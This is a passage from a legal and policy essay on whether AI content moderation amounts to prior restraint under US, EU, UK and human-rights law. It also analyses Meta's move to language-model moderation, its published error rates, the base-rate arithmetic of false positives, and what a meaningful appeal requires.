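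Under US law, the comparison with a licensing board fails if a company chooses to filter, because a prior restraint requires state action. For filters that a government requires, the third step is the weakest because it separates procedure from accuracy too sharply. Only people whose posts are blocked have to appeal and wait. Suppose a service receives 10 million acceptable comments a day. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it wrongly blocks 100,000 of them, and few of the people who wrote them will get a careful hearing. At 0.001%, it blocks 100, and the company could have a person review each one within the hour. The Freedman Court also considered errors, noting that Maryland's highest court had reversed the board in every reported case.

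The argument is still strong for contested speech. Readers may notice when a published post is removed, but hardly anyone except the author knows about a blocked upload, so outsiders have little chance to check a company's claims about accuracy. More basically, accuracy is measured against labels that somebody chose, and for a comment that may or may not be hateful, those labels may be wrong about what the law protects. Freedman required a court hearing with both sides present because the justices didn't trust a censor to settle such questions alone.

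In *Speech Regulation by Algorithm* (William & Mary Bill of Rights Journal), Enrique Armijo argues that a platform's moderation is itself protected speech, even when AI does it, so the First Amendment bars the government from regulating its content. But Armijo also thinks AI filtering before publication works much like a prior restraint, because users get no notice and no reasons that a layperson could understand. Armijo therefore wants platforms to give users many of the procedural rights that the First Amendment requires governments to provide.

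The complaint about reasons is weaker now that a language model can explain a verdict in plain English, even if the stated reason isn't always the real one. Armijo also argues that AI moderation necessarily catches too much, and that this would normally make a law unconstitutional. That comparison is less convincing, because courts strike down overinclusive laws for what the laws forbid, while a filter, like a human moderator, can misapply a narrow rule.

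### Blocking, removing, warning and refusing

People often use "censorship" for four practices that fit the doctrine to different degrees.

Blocking an upload is the closest fit to a prior restraint. Vargas Penagos defines an upload filter as any system that screens posts before publication, whether it uses a keyword list or a language model. TikTok has reported that its automated system reviews uploads before other people see them. A filter that holds a suspicious post for a human moderator also qualifies. Even if the post eventually appears, its author has had to wait for permission, and Vargas Penagos cites Llansó on the delays this can cause.

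Removing a post seconds after publication has almost the same effect as blocking it if only three people saw it, even though removal resembles Blackstone's other category, in which people publish first and face the consequences later. American cases also don't depend on whether a few copies got out first. The Rhode Island commission targeted books already in circulation, and the Court still described its work as a system of prior administrative restraints. If a government removed posts within seconds and without a court decision, a judge might well apply the same reasoning. The main practical difference is that someone may have read or saved a removed post and could confirm what it said.

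A warning before posting does not fit the idea of a prior restraint well if the user can ignore it. Many commenters in the McClatchy study reworded their comments after such a warning, but they were free not to. A warning becomes more like a restraint if it comes with a threat to suspend the account. Bantam Books shows that courts look at what happens to people who ignore official "advice".

A chatbot's refusal to draft a text is the furthest from prior restraint. If a model won't write a protest flyer, the user can write it unaided, ask a friend or try another model, and then publish it anywhere. The refusal withholds help with writing, whereas an upload filter controls a place where people publish. The loss is greater for people who depend on that help, such as those who are writing in a second language or have a disability that makes writing difficult. Refusals that follow repressive governments'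 limits on criticism are a serious concern because they make help unequal, but they are not prior restraints. A law that ordered every developer to refuse such requests would be different, because the government would be restricting a tool that people use to speak.

### Europe allows filtering, with safeguards

In Observer and Guardian v. the United Kingdom (1991), the European Court of Human Rights declined to adopt the American near-ban on prior restraints. It held that they are permissible but need "the most careful scrutiny", especially for news, which can lose its value after even a short delay.

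Article 17 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive makes large content-sharing services liable for copyrighted works that their users upload without permission, unless the services make their "best efforts" to keep out works that copyright owners have identified. The directive doesn't mention upload filters, but when Poland challenged it, the Court of Justice of the European Union found in *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022) that it required services to review uploads in advance, and that big services could do so only with automated tools. At the hearing, none of the directive's defenders could name an alternative.

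The Court also held the EU legislature responsible for this restriction on speech, although private companies would run the filters. Similarly, the judge in the US humanities grants case held the government responsible for ChatGPT's labels. EFF also argues that laws like the EU's effectively compel companies to filter when the legal risk of not filtering is too great.

The Court dismissed Poland's case because it considered the directive's safeguards sufficient:

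- Services must not block lawful uploads. This is a required result, whereas keeping out infringing works requires only best efforts.
- Users must be free to upload quotations, criticism, parody and similar uses of copyrighted work.
- Copyright owners must first supply the relevant information about their works.
- The law can't require a service to block an upload if finding it unlawful would take an independent assessment by the service.
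- Users must have a complaints procedure without undue delay and with human review, as well as access to independent dispute settlement and the courts.

These safeguards mostly limit what the law can require a filter to block, while Freedman limits how long a censor can block something without going to court. European users still have to complain before anyone restores their upload. The ban on blocking lawful content is hard to comply with, because a filter that recognises a film clip may not recognise that the clip is part of a parody.

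The limit on independent assessment matters most for language models. Software can match an upload to a known song without interpreting it, but a model deciding whether a new comment is hateful has to make the kind of assessment that Article 17 can't require. The judgment doesn't stop platforms from using models this way voluntarily, however. Bloch-Wehba (2020) warns in *Automation in Moderation* that platforms tend to block too much when the law makes heavy demands but doesn't specify how to meet them.

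The European Court of Human Rights has also encouraged filtering. In Delfi v. Estonia (2015), it accepted that a news site could be liable for hateful comments that had stayed up for six weeks, even though the site had a word filter. Two dissenting judges warned that such liability would push sites into constant advance screening, which they considered a blanket prior restraint. In Sanchez v. France (2023), the court called some automatic filtering or moderation after posting "desirable" for clearly unlawful comments.

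### New duties to screen in 2025 and 2026

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025) went further than the copyright ruling. In 2018 an unknown person falsely advertised a woman's sexual services on a Romanian marketplace run by the company Russmedia, using her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed the advertisement within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it. The Court ruled that marketplaces must identify advertisements containing sensitive personal data before publication and check whether the advertiser is the person described. If not, they must refuse the advertisement unless the person described has explicitly consented or another legal exemption applies.

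This is a strong case for screening, because even a fast removal came too late. The ruling went against the advice of the court's Advocate General, who had said that marketplaces needn't check advertisements systematically before publication (Euronews, 2025). Its scope is unsettled. Conventus Law sees little in the ruling to stop the same reasoning from applying to ordinary posts, which platforms receive in far greater numbers.

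EU data-protection law also treats racial or ethnic origin as sensitive. If courts extended the ruling to comments and no exemption applied, a site might have to confirm the identity of someone posting under her own name before publishing "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment". This would make it harder for people to speak about themselves, although the rule is meant to protect them from impersonation.

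Britain is also expanding proactive screening. In May 2026 the media regulator, Ofcom, recommended that certain services use hash matching to detect intimate images shared without consent. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) of 16 November adds hash matching for terrorism content and, for certain services, technology to detect child abuse images nobody has identified before. The November measures still have to go through Parliament.

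Hash matching repeats a decision somebody has already made about a particular image, while software that detects new images has to make the decision itself. For child abuse images, the standard is clear enough that few people would object to automated detection on free-speech grounds, though a mistake could have terrible consequences for the person accused. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on using proactive technology for a broader range of harms, and its 2025 proposals mentioned fraud and illegal suicide content. These would be much harder for a model to judge, because a post encouraging suicide can share most of its words with one from a survivor.

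A recommendation to detect material doesn't necessarily require a service to block it before publication. But the bill that became the Online Safety Act included a duty to prevent users from "encountering" certain illegal content. The Open Rights Group's *Legal Advice on Prior Restraint Provisions in the Online Safety Bill* treated this duty as a prior restraint. Ofcom explains that the Act also lets it order services to use particular technologies, but only after the government has published minimum standards of accuracy and Ofcom has set up a process to accredit tools that meet them. An accuracy standard would at least let outsiders test a tool before the government imposed it, but on Llansó's view it wouldn't replace a prompt hearing for someone whose post never appeared.

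## Do free-speech limits apply when a private company delegates to a model?

The First Amendment restrains only state action, meaning conduct attributable to government. An American user therefore generally has no constitutional claim when the owner of a news site installs a filter to get a calmer comment section. If a government ordered the site to install the same filter, users could challenge the order in court as a restriction on speech. A private site that removes "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" makes a mistake but doesn't violate the First Amendment, whether a moderator or a model made the decision.

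In Lindke v. Freed (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a public official's online moderation counts as state action only if the official has actual authority to speak for the state and claims to be using it. The case concerned James Freed, the city manager of Port Huron, Michigan, who had deleted a resident's critical comments from a Facebook page that mixed family news with city business. The First Amendment would apply if a city let a model delete comments from its official page, but not if Facebook used the same model to delete the same comments under its own rules.

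### Moderation as a company's own speech

Companies also have speech rights, which they can use against governments that try to control their moderation. In 2021 Texas prohibited large platforms from removing, demoting or labelling posts because of their viewpoint, and Florida passed a similar law. Texas's governor said the companies were silencing conservatives. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, challenged both laws, and the Supreme Court considered the cases together in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024).

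Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion compares a social media feed to a newspaper's opinion page or a parade. Other people supply the content, but whoever selects and arranges it creates their own expressive product. Texas's lawyer conceded that the state's law would let a platform remove every post about Al-Qaeda, but not just the posts supporting the group. Texas said it aimed to prevent "viewpoint discrimination". Kagan replied that the phrase describes what governments may not do, and that a state can't override private editors to get a better balance of opinions.

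This protection has a practical justification. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Free Speech and Private Power* points out that the First Amendment prevents the government from restricting most misinformation, so readers rely on newspapers, journals and other private editors to filter it out.

The ruling was narrower than this reasoning suggests. NetChoice had challenged the laws in all their applications, which lawyers call a facial challenge, but nobody had worked out how the laws would affect direct messages or companies such as Uber and Etsy. The Court therefore sent both cases back without striking down either law. Its discussion of editorial rights covers Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage, but the Court did not decide the status of feeds that respond only to what users do. Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed only with the result, wrote that the only binding holding was that the facial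 challenge failed. But five justices joined the discussion of editorial rights in full, and they wrote it to guide the lower courts.

A business can also host speech without acting as an editor. As the Congressional Research Service notes, the Court once let a state require a shopping centre to admit students who wanted to hand out pamphlets. The owner wasn't expressing anything by choosing whom to let in. A platform that leaves its moderation to a model could resemble either the parade or the shopping centre, depending on how much its owners decided.

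### The owner who asks for "hateful" posts to go

Barrett joined Kagan's opinion but also wrote her own. She wrote that if people decide to remove posts supporting a certain candidate and build an algorithm to find and delete them, the First Amendment would protect that decision even if no person reviewed the deletions, because the algorithm would only be carrying it out. She then considered owners who "hand the reins to an AI tool" and tell it simply to remove "hateful" content. She asked whether a human being has chosen not to express a particular point of view if a language model determines what is hateful, but she didn't answer the question.

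Her example is a bare instruction. Suppose the news site's owner gives a model such an instruction, and the model removes the comment that begins "As a Black woman". A state then passes a law like Texas's, and the owner claims a First Amendment right to exclude the comment.

The owner chose to exclude hateful comments, and that choice expresses a value. But they never decided that this comment was hateful, and might be embarrassed to learn that the model had labelled it that way. By contrast, the parade organisers in Hurley, a 1995 case Kagan relies on, knew which group they were turning away and why.

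The same instruction can involve very different amounts of human choice. One owner might try several models on 200 old comments and pick the one whose verdicts best match their own idea of hatefulness. This is an editorial choice, even though the owner never wrote a definition. Another might accept whatever model came with the website's software and never look at the results. Barrett's doubt is most likely to be justified in the second case.

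A written policy strengthens the owner's free-speech claim because it records what a person decided. But Barrett's example of protected moderation assumes that the algorithm carries out that decision. Models sometimes keep flagging a text after researchers delete the rule it broke, so a court might have to ask whether a removal came from the owner's policy or from the model's training. Courts shouldn't demand perfect compliance from the model, though, since a newspaper doesn't lose its editorial rights when an employee misreads a letter and rejects it.

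### Does delegation weaken the right?

Peters, in *Machine Manipulation*, a Colorado Law Review note that predates the Moody ruling, argues that a platform's free-speech interest deserves less weight when it delegates decisions to AI. The law protects editors partly so that people can decide for themselves which ideas deserve expression. Peters distinguishes the right to be free of government interference from the control a person actually exercises, and argues that a platform that delegates to AI keeps the right but gives up much of the control. A trial judge in the Florida case had similarly found that well over 99% of what appears on a platform is never reviewed by a person there.

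Alito raised a related doubt in Moody, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch. He wrote that even the programmers who build AI systems often can't explain their decisions, and asked, "Are such decisions equally expressive as the decisions made by humans?" He also suggested that platforms that leave all curation to others, as Reddit says it largely does with its users, can hardly claim that the result expresses their own views. Peters accepts that an editor can delegate to people without losing protection, because contracts and shared human assumptions constrain people in ways they don't constrain AI.

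In *AI + 1A*, written for the policy group TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) replies that developers make editorial choices when they select training data, set a model's objectives and build its guardrails. When Google's image generator produced pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in 2024, people blamed Google, which quickly changed the generator. Jackson Pollock didn't know where every drop of paint would land, but nobody doubts that the First Amendment protects his paintings. Barthold concludes that the First Amendment protects a model's output if the final product is expressive and a human made some choice anywhere in the chain that produced it.

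Barthold mainly defends what chatbots write, and the argument needs an extra step to cover moderation. The choices it describes usually belong to the model's developer, but the news site is claiming the right. The site can answer that newspapers print syndicated columns they didn't edit, so adopting another company's selection can also be expressive. That argument is harder to make if the site's owner doesn't know what the model selects. Barrett also noted that foreign companies located abroad have no First Amendment rights. An American site that uses a Chinese model would therefore have to rely on its own choices rather than the developer's.

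For removals, Barthold's argument is stronger in most cases. Peters draws much of the evidence from recommendation systems that learn to hold users' attention, sometimes in ways their designers didn't intend. An operator who instructs a model to remove hateful posts expresses a judgement about what people should say to each other, unlike one who instructs a system to maximise viewing time. Operators can also rewrite a prompt far more easily than they can redirect a recommendation system. But "some human choice anywhere" is too weak a test, because almost any automated process would pass it.

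### What judges have done with Barrett's questions

None of the cases Barthold lists as relying on the concurrence involved a language model that removed posts. The best known, Garcia v. Character Technologies, concerned a chatbot's output. A mother sued the company after her teenage son died by suicide following conversations with one of its chatbots. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. She wrote that the defendants hadn't explained why words assembled by a language model are speech (Brittain, 2025, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide*). She relied on Barrett's question about human choice, but held only that she wasn't prepared to call the output speech "at this stage". The parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning.

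AEI criticises Conway for relying on a speculative opinion by Barrett that no other justice joined. The criticism is fair regarding how much weight Conway gave the opinion. Barrett asked about removing posts, and the answers wouldn't necessarily apply to a chatbot conversation, where the user asks for the text.

A federal appeals court used the concurrence more cautiously in a dispute over California's limits on personalised feeds for children. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Nelson (2025) wrote that an algorithm is more likely to be expressive the more it carries out human editorial directions, and probably isn't expressive if it only gives users what they seem to want. The court held that NetChoice couldn't challenge the feed rules on its members' behalf without more evidence about how each member's algorithm works.

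This approach could make editorial rights burdensome to claim. A platform that wanted protection for its AI moderation might have to show a court its prompt, its tests and its reasons for choosing the model. A platform owner who had accepted the default would have little evidence to offer.

Other justices may also share Barrett's question, although she wrote alone. The Volokh Conspiracy counts her, Alito, Thomas, Gorsuch and perhaps Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson as open to some limits on the protection of curated material. Jackson said only that the Court should avoid deciding more than it had to, so the count includes justices who have left the question open and might not vote for such limits.

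### Can a company claim the choice but not the consequences?

Companies have reasons to describe a model's verdict differently to different audiences. A platform may tell an angry user that an automated system made an error, but tell a court that its moderation expresses its values. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, points to a similar difficulty in Garcia. The defendants invoked chatbot users' right to receive speech, and the post raises the question of what First Amendment role the defendants themselves had if they didn't claim to be the publishers.

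Treating recommendations as a platform's own expression can expose the platform to lawsuits. Section 230, a federal statute, generally shields platforms from liability for content that other people post. In Anderson v. TikTok (2024), a ten-year-old girl had died after TikTok's algorithm recommended a video of a dangerous challenge. A federal appeals court reasoned that if recommendations are a platform's own expression, as Moody suggests, Section 230 doesn't cover them, and it let part of the family's lawsuit continue.

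Removals raise a different problem under the same statute, which also protects companies that in good faith remove material they consider objectionable. If nobody at the company had any view of what "hateful" meant, a user's lawyer could question whether the company itself considered the material objectionable.

A publisher can have editorial freedom and still be held responsible for its choices. A newspaper has the right to choose which letters it prints, but the subject of a false and damaging letter can sue it for libel. Likewise, a company that calls a model's verdicts its own choices should be ready to explain and correct them. If it says the choices aren't its own, it gives legislators a better argument for regulating them, for instance by requiring human review. Users' rights would still limit what legislators could require. A law that made models delete posts criticizing the governor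 would violate the rights of the users who wrote them, even if the company had no rights at stake.

A rule that gave more protection to companies with written policies would have the added benefit of giving owners a legal reason to decide what they mean by "hateful", test whether the model applies that meaning, and keep the records.

### When officials lean on the company

The government can also restrict speech through a company that appears to be acting freely. In NRA v. Vullo (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to be lenient about an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. Drawing on the case about Rhode Island's lists of unsuitable books, the Supreme Court held unanimously that this would violate the First Amendment if true. Officials may criticise speech and try to persuade companies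 to drop it, but they may not threaten companies into suppressing it for them.

Such pressure can be hard for users to prove. In Murthy v. Missouri (2024), two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. Justice Barrett, writing for six justices, held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring a case. They hadn't shown that the officials, rather than the platforms' own judgement, were likely to cause the restrictions they feared. Some platforms had begun to restrict such posts before the officials contacted them. The Court didn't decide whether the officials had coerced the platforms.

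Language models could make government pressure on platforms easier or harder to trace. An official who persuaded a platform to add one sentence to its model's prompt could affect millions of posts by the next morning. But a dated record of the prompt would show when the sentence was added, which is better evidence than a user could get about instructions passed among thousands of moderators. If the official pressured the model's developer instead, the platform might never learn about it, and a user would have to trace a removal through two companies.

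Government purchasing rules could have a similar effect without threats. Barthold describes a July 2025 executive order that requires language models used by the federal government to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", free of what it calls ideological dogmas such as DEI. Barthold thinks the order may be constitutional because it covers only the government's own tools. But a developer that changed a shared model to win federal contracts would pass the changes on to private sites that use it. A user whose post then disappeared would have an even weaker claim than the users in Murthy, because no official would have asked anyone to remove anything.

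### The case over monitoring visa holders' posts

When a government agency uses AI itself, as in the humanities-grants case, no private company's editorial rights complicate the question. A pending lawsuit in New York concerns surveillance rather than grants. Three unions representing car workers, communications workers and teachers filed it in October 2025 against the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies.

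UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the agencies use AI and other automated tools to search the posts of visa holders and permanent residents for opinions the government dislikes, and that they threaten people with immigration enforcement over what they find. The unions say that members have deleted accounts, stayed away from protests and left leadership roles. They say the targeted opinions include criticism of the United States, certain comments about the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk, and "hateful ideology". If software did search for "hateful ideology", officials would face Barrett's question about what "hateful" means, but they would have no editorial right to rely on.

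The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions Challenge Alleged Government Surveillance Program Targeting Noncitizens* lists a March 2025 State Department initiative, "Catch and Revoke", to cancel the visas of students the department considered "pro-Hamas". Later that month the department told consular officers to review student-visa applicants' social media for links to terrorism. These policies show that officials examined people's posts, but not what the AI tools do, how the agencies instruct them or whether the tools select people by viewpoint. The court had made no findings on those questions by mid-May 2026.

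The government argues for dismissal in the U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York's *Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), dated 14 May, and Law360's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America* (2026) reports that standing is in dispute. Unlike the users in Murthy, the unions don't have to trace their harm through a platform. But in Laird v. Tatum (1972), the Supreme Court held that people can't sue over government surveillance merely because knowing about it makes them afraid to speak. The unions' evidence of lost members and actual enforcement may therefore matter as much as any evidence they have about AI.

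In a separate case, on 14 July 2026, a federal judge in Washington temporarily blocked a policy that let officials deny or cancel visas because of a person's work in content moderation, fact-checking or misinformation research. Biz Legal Services' *Judge Halts Visa Denials Tied to Social Media Work* (2026) reports that the judge considered the policy viewpoint discrimination. The ruling concerns people's jobs, so it doesn't support the unions' allegations about AI. It is relevant to government pressure, because a platform may moderate differently if its staff could lose their visas for doing that work.

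### What human-rights law adds

International human-rights law offers a way to judge a company's moderation without first finding state action. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and share information. Governments may restrict it only if the restriction passes three tests:

1. Legality: a law must set out the restriction clearly enough for people to follow it.
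2. Legitimate aim: the restriction must protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals.
3. Necessity and proportionality: the restriction must actually serve that aim, and must not limit speech more than the aim requires.

The Covenant binds states, but under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies also have a responsibility to respect human rights. Wisniak applies both documents to language models. On this view, platforms may set stricter rules than a government could, but their rules and practices should still be necessary, proportionate and non-discriminatory.

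A bare instruction to remove hateful comments does badly on both legality and fair warning. Protecting people from abuse is clearly a legitimate aim. Under the necessity test, the site must consider milder measures, such as labelling a comment or moving it down the page, and the measure it uses must work. Wisniak cites a language-model moderation system that correctly left up 92.3% of acceptable posts but caught only 43.1% of those that broke the rules. Such a system could do little for the people it was supposed to protect, who may stop posting if abuse stays up.

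This standard is stricter than American constitutional law, which lets a private site remove a comment for a bad reason or no reason. It also applies across borders, which suits companies that use one model to moderate in many countries. But it fits private forums imperfectly. A knitting forum that deletes political arguments isn't protecting public order or anyone's reputation, yet few people would say it violates human rights. The tests make most sense for very large platforms, whose users have few comparable alternatives.

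Enforcement is the main weakness. The Guiding Principles aren't a treaty, and a user can't take a company to court for breaching them. The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992 but declared that its main provisions don't by themselves create rights enforceable in American courts. The Oversight Board applies human-rights standards to Meta's decisions, and Meta has agreed to follow its rulings on individual posts. But the Board hears only a tiny share of disputes, and other companies have no obligation to follow its rulings.

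Governments could write the standards into law, and under the Covenant they are expected to protect people from undue private interference with their speech. But in the United States, a law restricting which posts platforms may remove would conflict with the editorial rights in Moody, unless a court decided that a company had delegated so much to its model that it no longer made any editorial choices to protect. The European Union has more freedom to act, and already gives users of large platforms a legal right to receive reasons for moderation decisions and to appeal them.

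## How often is the model wrong, and can the speaker appeal?

The value of a legal right to reasons and an appeal depends on how often the platform is wrong and who hears the complaint. Meta is a good company to study on both questions because in 2026 it moved much of the review on Facebook and Instagram from people to language models, and it publishes some figures about its mistakes.

### Meta's shift to language models

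In March 2026 Meta announced that it would rely less on the outside companies that supply its reviewers and more on AI. The new tools use language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta reported that in early tests the tools caught twice as much forbidden sexual solicitation as its review teams did and made mistakes at a rate more than 60% lower. The company promised to deploy the tools only after they consistently outperformed its current methods.

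In June the Financial Times reported that models at Meta had already taken over about half of the review requests that used to go to people. Meta wanted them to handle nine in ten of these requests for certain types of content by the end of the year, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* cites an insider who said that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout.

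The New York Times described wrongful bans, and *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells the story of Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband and had nearly a million followers. Meta accused her of fraud and deception, rejected her appeal a week later and told her she couldn't request another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

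The Times asked Meta about five banned accounts, according to Xiao Yu (2026), in *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位*, a Chinese summary of the newspaper's report. Meta answered that it had banned two by mistake, including the Hansons', that hackers had taken over two others, and that the fifth ban was justified. Meta also said that its older AI tools had banned all five, so these cases are evidence about what happens to people after an automated system wrongly bans them, not evidence against the new language models.

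An error count also depends heavily on how errors are defined. Meta considered the bans on the hacked accounts correct because the hackers had broken its child-safety rules. One of those accounts belonged to JuneteenthNY, a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the United States. Its head, Athenia Rodney, lost six accounts over abuse material that hackers were responsible for. Rodney would call those bans mistakes, but Meta might not count them as mistakes in its statistics.

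In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the AI systems handled nuance poorly, particularly outside English, and removed posts they shouldn't have. Some teams had lost as much as half their staff. One employee said that even people who knew someone at Meta now found it much harder to reach anyone who could help (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), another summary of the same article, adds that the monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026.

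None of this evidence gives an error rate, because employees hear about the cases that go wrong, and a monitoring group's count rises as more people learn that the group exists. The employees' remarks about staffing deserve more weight, because employees know from their own work whether the teams that used to correct mistakes still exist.

### What would it take to check "13 percent fewer mistakes"?

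Meta answered the critics in June, July and November with the same two figures. It said that, on average, its new systems make 13% fewer enforcement mistakes than people do and find 10% more actual violations.

Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts and are right about 900 of them. A model that finds 10% more violations removes 990 posts correctly. If "13% fewer mistakes" refers to the number of wrongful removals, the model wrongly removes 87 posts instead of 100. If it refers to the share of removals that are wrong, that share falls from 10% to 8.7%, or about 94 wrongful removals. Either improvement would be modest, and most of the people whose posts were wrongly removed before would be no better off. "Mistakes" could also include violations that the reviewer missed, which would change the calculation.

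To judge the claim, an outsider would also need to know which people the models outperformed. Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. If those reviewers supplied the correct answers, the models must have outperformed other people, perhaps contractors working quickly through a queue. That would still be useful, since contractors did much of the work, but it wouldn't show that a model is as good as a specialist.

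The choice of posts matters just as much. Meta's March figure for sexual solicitation was a drop of more than 60% in mistakes. If the average drop is only 13%, the models presumably improve much less in some other categories, and may do worse than people in a few. Those could be the categories where the rules are hardest to apply, such as hateful conduct. The average could also hide poor results in the languages the employees complained about.

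It's also unclear which model the figures describe. The Financial Times reported that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. But the percentages Meta attributed to its "latest tests" in November were identical to those it gave in June. The two models may have scored the same, or Meta may have kept quoting an older result.

heise reports that the models learned partly from human reviewers' earlier decisions in appeals. If Meta tested the models against the same kind of decisions, a model could score well by copying the reviewers' habits, including bad ones.

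Publishing Meta's test results would settle most of these questions. Within days of the March announcement, the Oversight Board's co-chairs welcomed the possible benefits but urged Meta to share the results of its testing and red-teaming, which is deliberately trying to make a system fail (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*). They wanted others to be able to see how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. Some employees told the Financial Times that Meta's performance measures were insufficient, which the company disputes.

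### Why a 1% error rate can make half of all flags wrong

Suppose a platform receives a billion posts, and 1% of them break its rules. Its model catches 98% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the acceptable posts:

| | Break the rules | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.8 million | 9.9 million | 19.7 million |
| Not flagged | 0.2 million | 980.1 million | 980.3 million |
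| All posts | 10 million | 990 million | 1 billion |

The model judges 99% of posts correctly, but 9.9 million of its 19.7 million flags are wrong. Acceptable posts outnumber violations by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging a small share of them produces about as many wrong flags as correct ones.

If $b$ is the share of posts that break the rules, $R$ the share of those that the model catches, and $f$ its false-positive rate, then the share of flags that are correct, or precision, is

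$$P = \frac{Rb}{Rb + f(1-b)}$$

With the numbers above, $P$ is just under 0.5. If only 0.1% of posts broke the rules, the same model's precision would fall to about 0.09, and about 91% of its flags would be wrong. Members of a well-behaved forum can therefore face a higher share of wrong flags than members of an abusive one, even when both forums use the same model. For the same reason, a platform learns little from an accuracy figure unless its own posts resemble the test set.

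Meta's systems do much better than this invented model. Meta estimates in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) that about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct at the end of the first half of 2026. For 91% of its removals to be correct, the invented model could wrongly flag only about 0.1% of acceptable posts, a tenth of the rate I assumed for the table.

About one removal in eleven on Facebook was a mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives a similar rate of about one in ten, and adds that less than one in a thousand of all pieces of content was wrongly removed. The second figure is far lower because it counts all content, nearly all of which was never in danger of removal. It could still mean a very large number of mistakes. Users produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content in a quarter, and a rate just under 0.1% would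 mean nearly 200 million wrongful removals for every 200 billion pieces.

Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the estimate comes from people labelling samples of removed content, sometimes two to an item, with a third to settle disagreements. This method is sensible, but the labellers check whether a removal followed Meta's policies, so a removal under a bad rule counts as correct. The global average can hide higher error rates for some dialects and communities. It also combines the decisions of older software, people and language models, and it measures mistakes on pieces of content, not how many accounts Meta closed by mistake.

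The trend is mildly encouraging for Meta. Precision on Instagram was a little over 87% in the third quarter of 2025, before language models took over so much of the work. However, Meta had also begun to focus its automated systems more on serious violations, which should reduce mistakes regardless of the technology used.

Averages also hide sudden failures. Meta disclosed that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives during a brief period in late 2025. On 17 October 2026, it suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, at the height of the coalition's national day of action. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) reports that the suspension lasted about 90 minutes. Meta's spokesman first blamed unusually heavy posting, then said the next day that security software had reacted to a tool reading profiles and posts in bursts. No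 language model seems to have judged the coalition's speech, but the case shows what an error rate leaves out. Meta's precision estimate covers content, not accounts, so it wouldn't include this suspension. Even in a tally of wrongful suspensions, it would count as one brief mistake, though it happened when the coalition most needed its account.

### What an appeal needs

Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost her Instagram account and her 20-year-old Facebook profile on 24 September 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on reports by The Canadian Press and CBC News. Meta told her only that the profile "doesn't follow our rules". Within minutes of appealing, she learned that her case was closed and that she couldn't appeal again. She could reach chatbots but no person. Meta didn't answer reporters' specific questions about her, so nobody outside the company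 can tell whether the ban was right.

Ault did receive notice, which people need before they can appeal. People notice when they lose an account, but they may never learn that a platform has stopped showing their posts to others.

A user also has to know which rule the platform applied. Someone accused of fraud would gather different evidence than someone accused of posting a slur, and Ault couldn't gather either kind.

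The reason a site gives for removing a comment has to contain something the user can dispute. Suppose a site removes "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" and explains that the previous comment called for violence. The commenter can reply that the previous comment complained about bus fares. If the site says only that the comment was hateful, the commenter can dispute only the verdict. A model's stated reason may not be what caused its verdict, so if the user refutes that reason, the site should have to restore the comment or give a new reason that the user can answer.

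Somebody or something other than the original decision-maker has to look at the case, or the appeal will usually just repeat the mistake.

Finally, an appeal should be able to change the rule as well as the result. If the site restores this comment but doesn't change the prompt or threshold, the next Black woman who posts a similar comment agreeing with someone will have to appeal too. A reviewer who keeps seeing the same mistake needs a way to reach whoever can edit the policy or retrain the model.

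### Can a second model hear the appeal?

Return to the invented platform and suppose that every user whose post the model flagged appeals. The result depends on whether the reviewer shares the first model's mistakes:

| Reviewer | Acceptable posts that stay down | Violations that go back up |
|---|---|---|
| The same model with the same input and no randomness | 9.9 million | 0 |
| A second model, equally accurate, whose errors are independent | 99,000 | 196,000 |
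| A second model that repeats 40% of the wrongful flags and 99% of the correct ones | 3.96 million | 98,000 |

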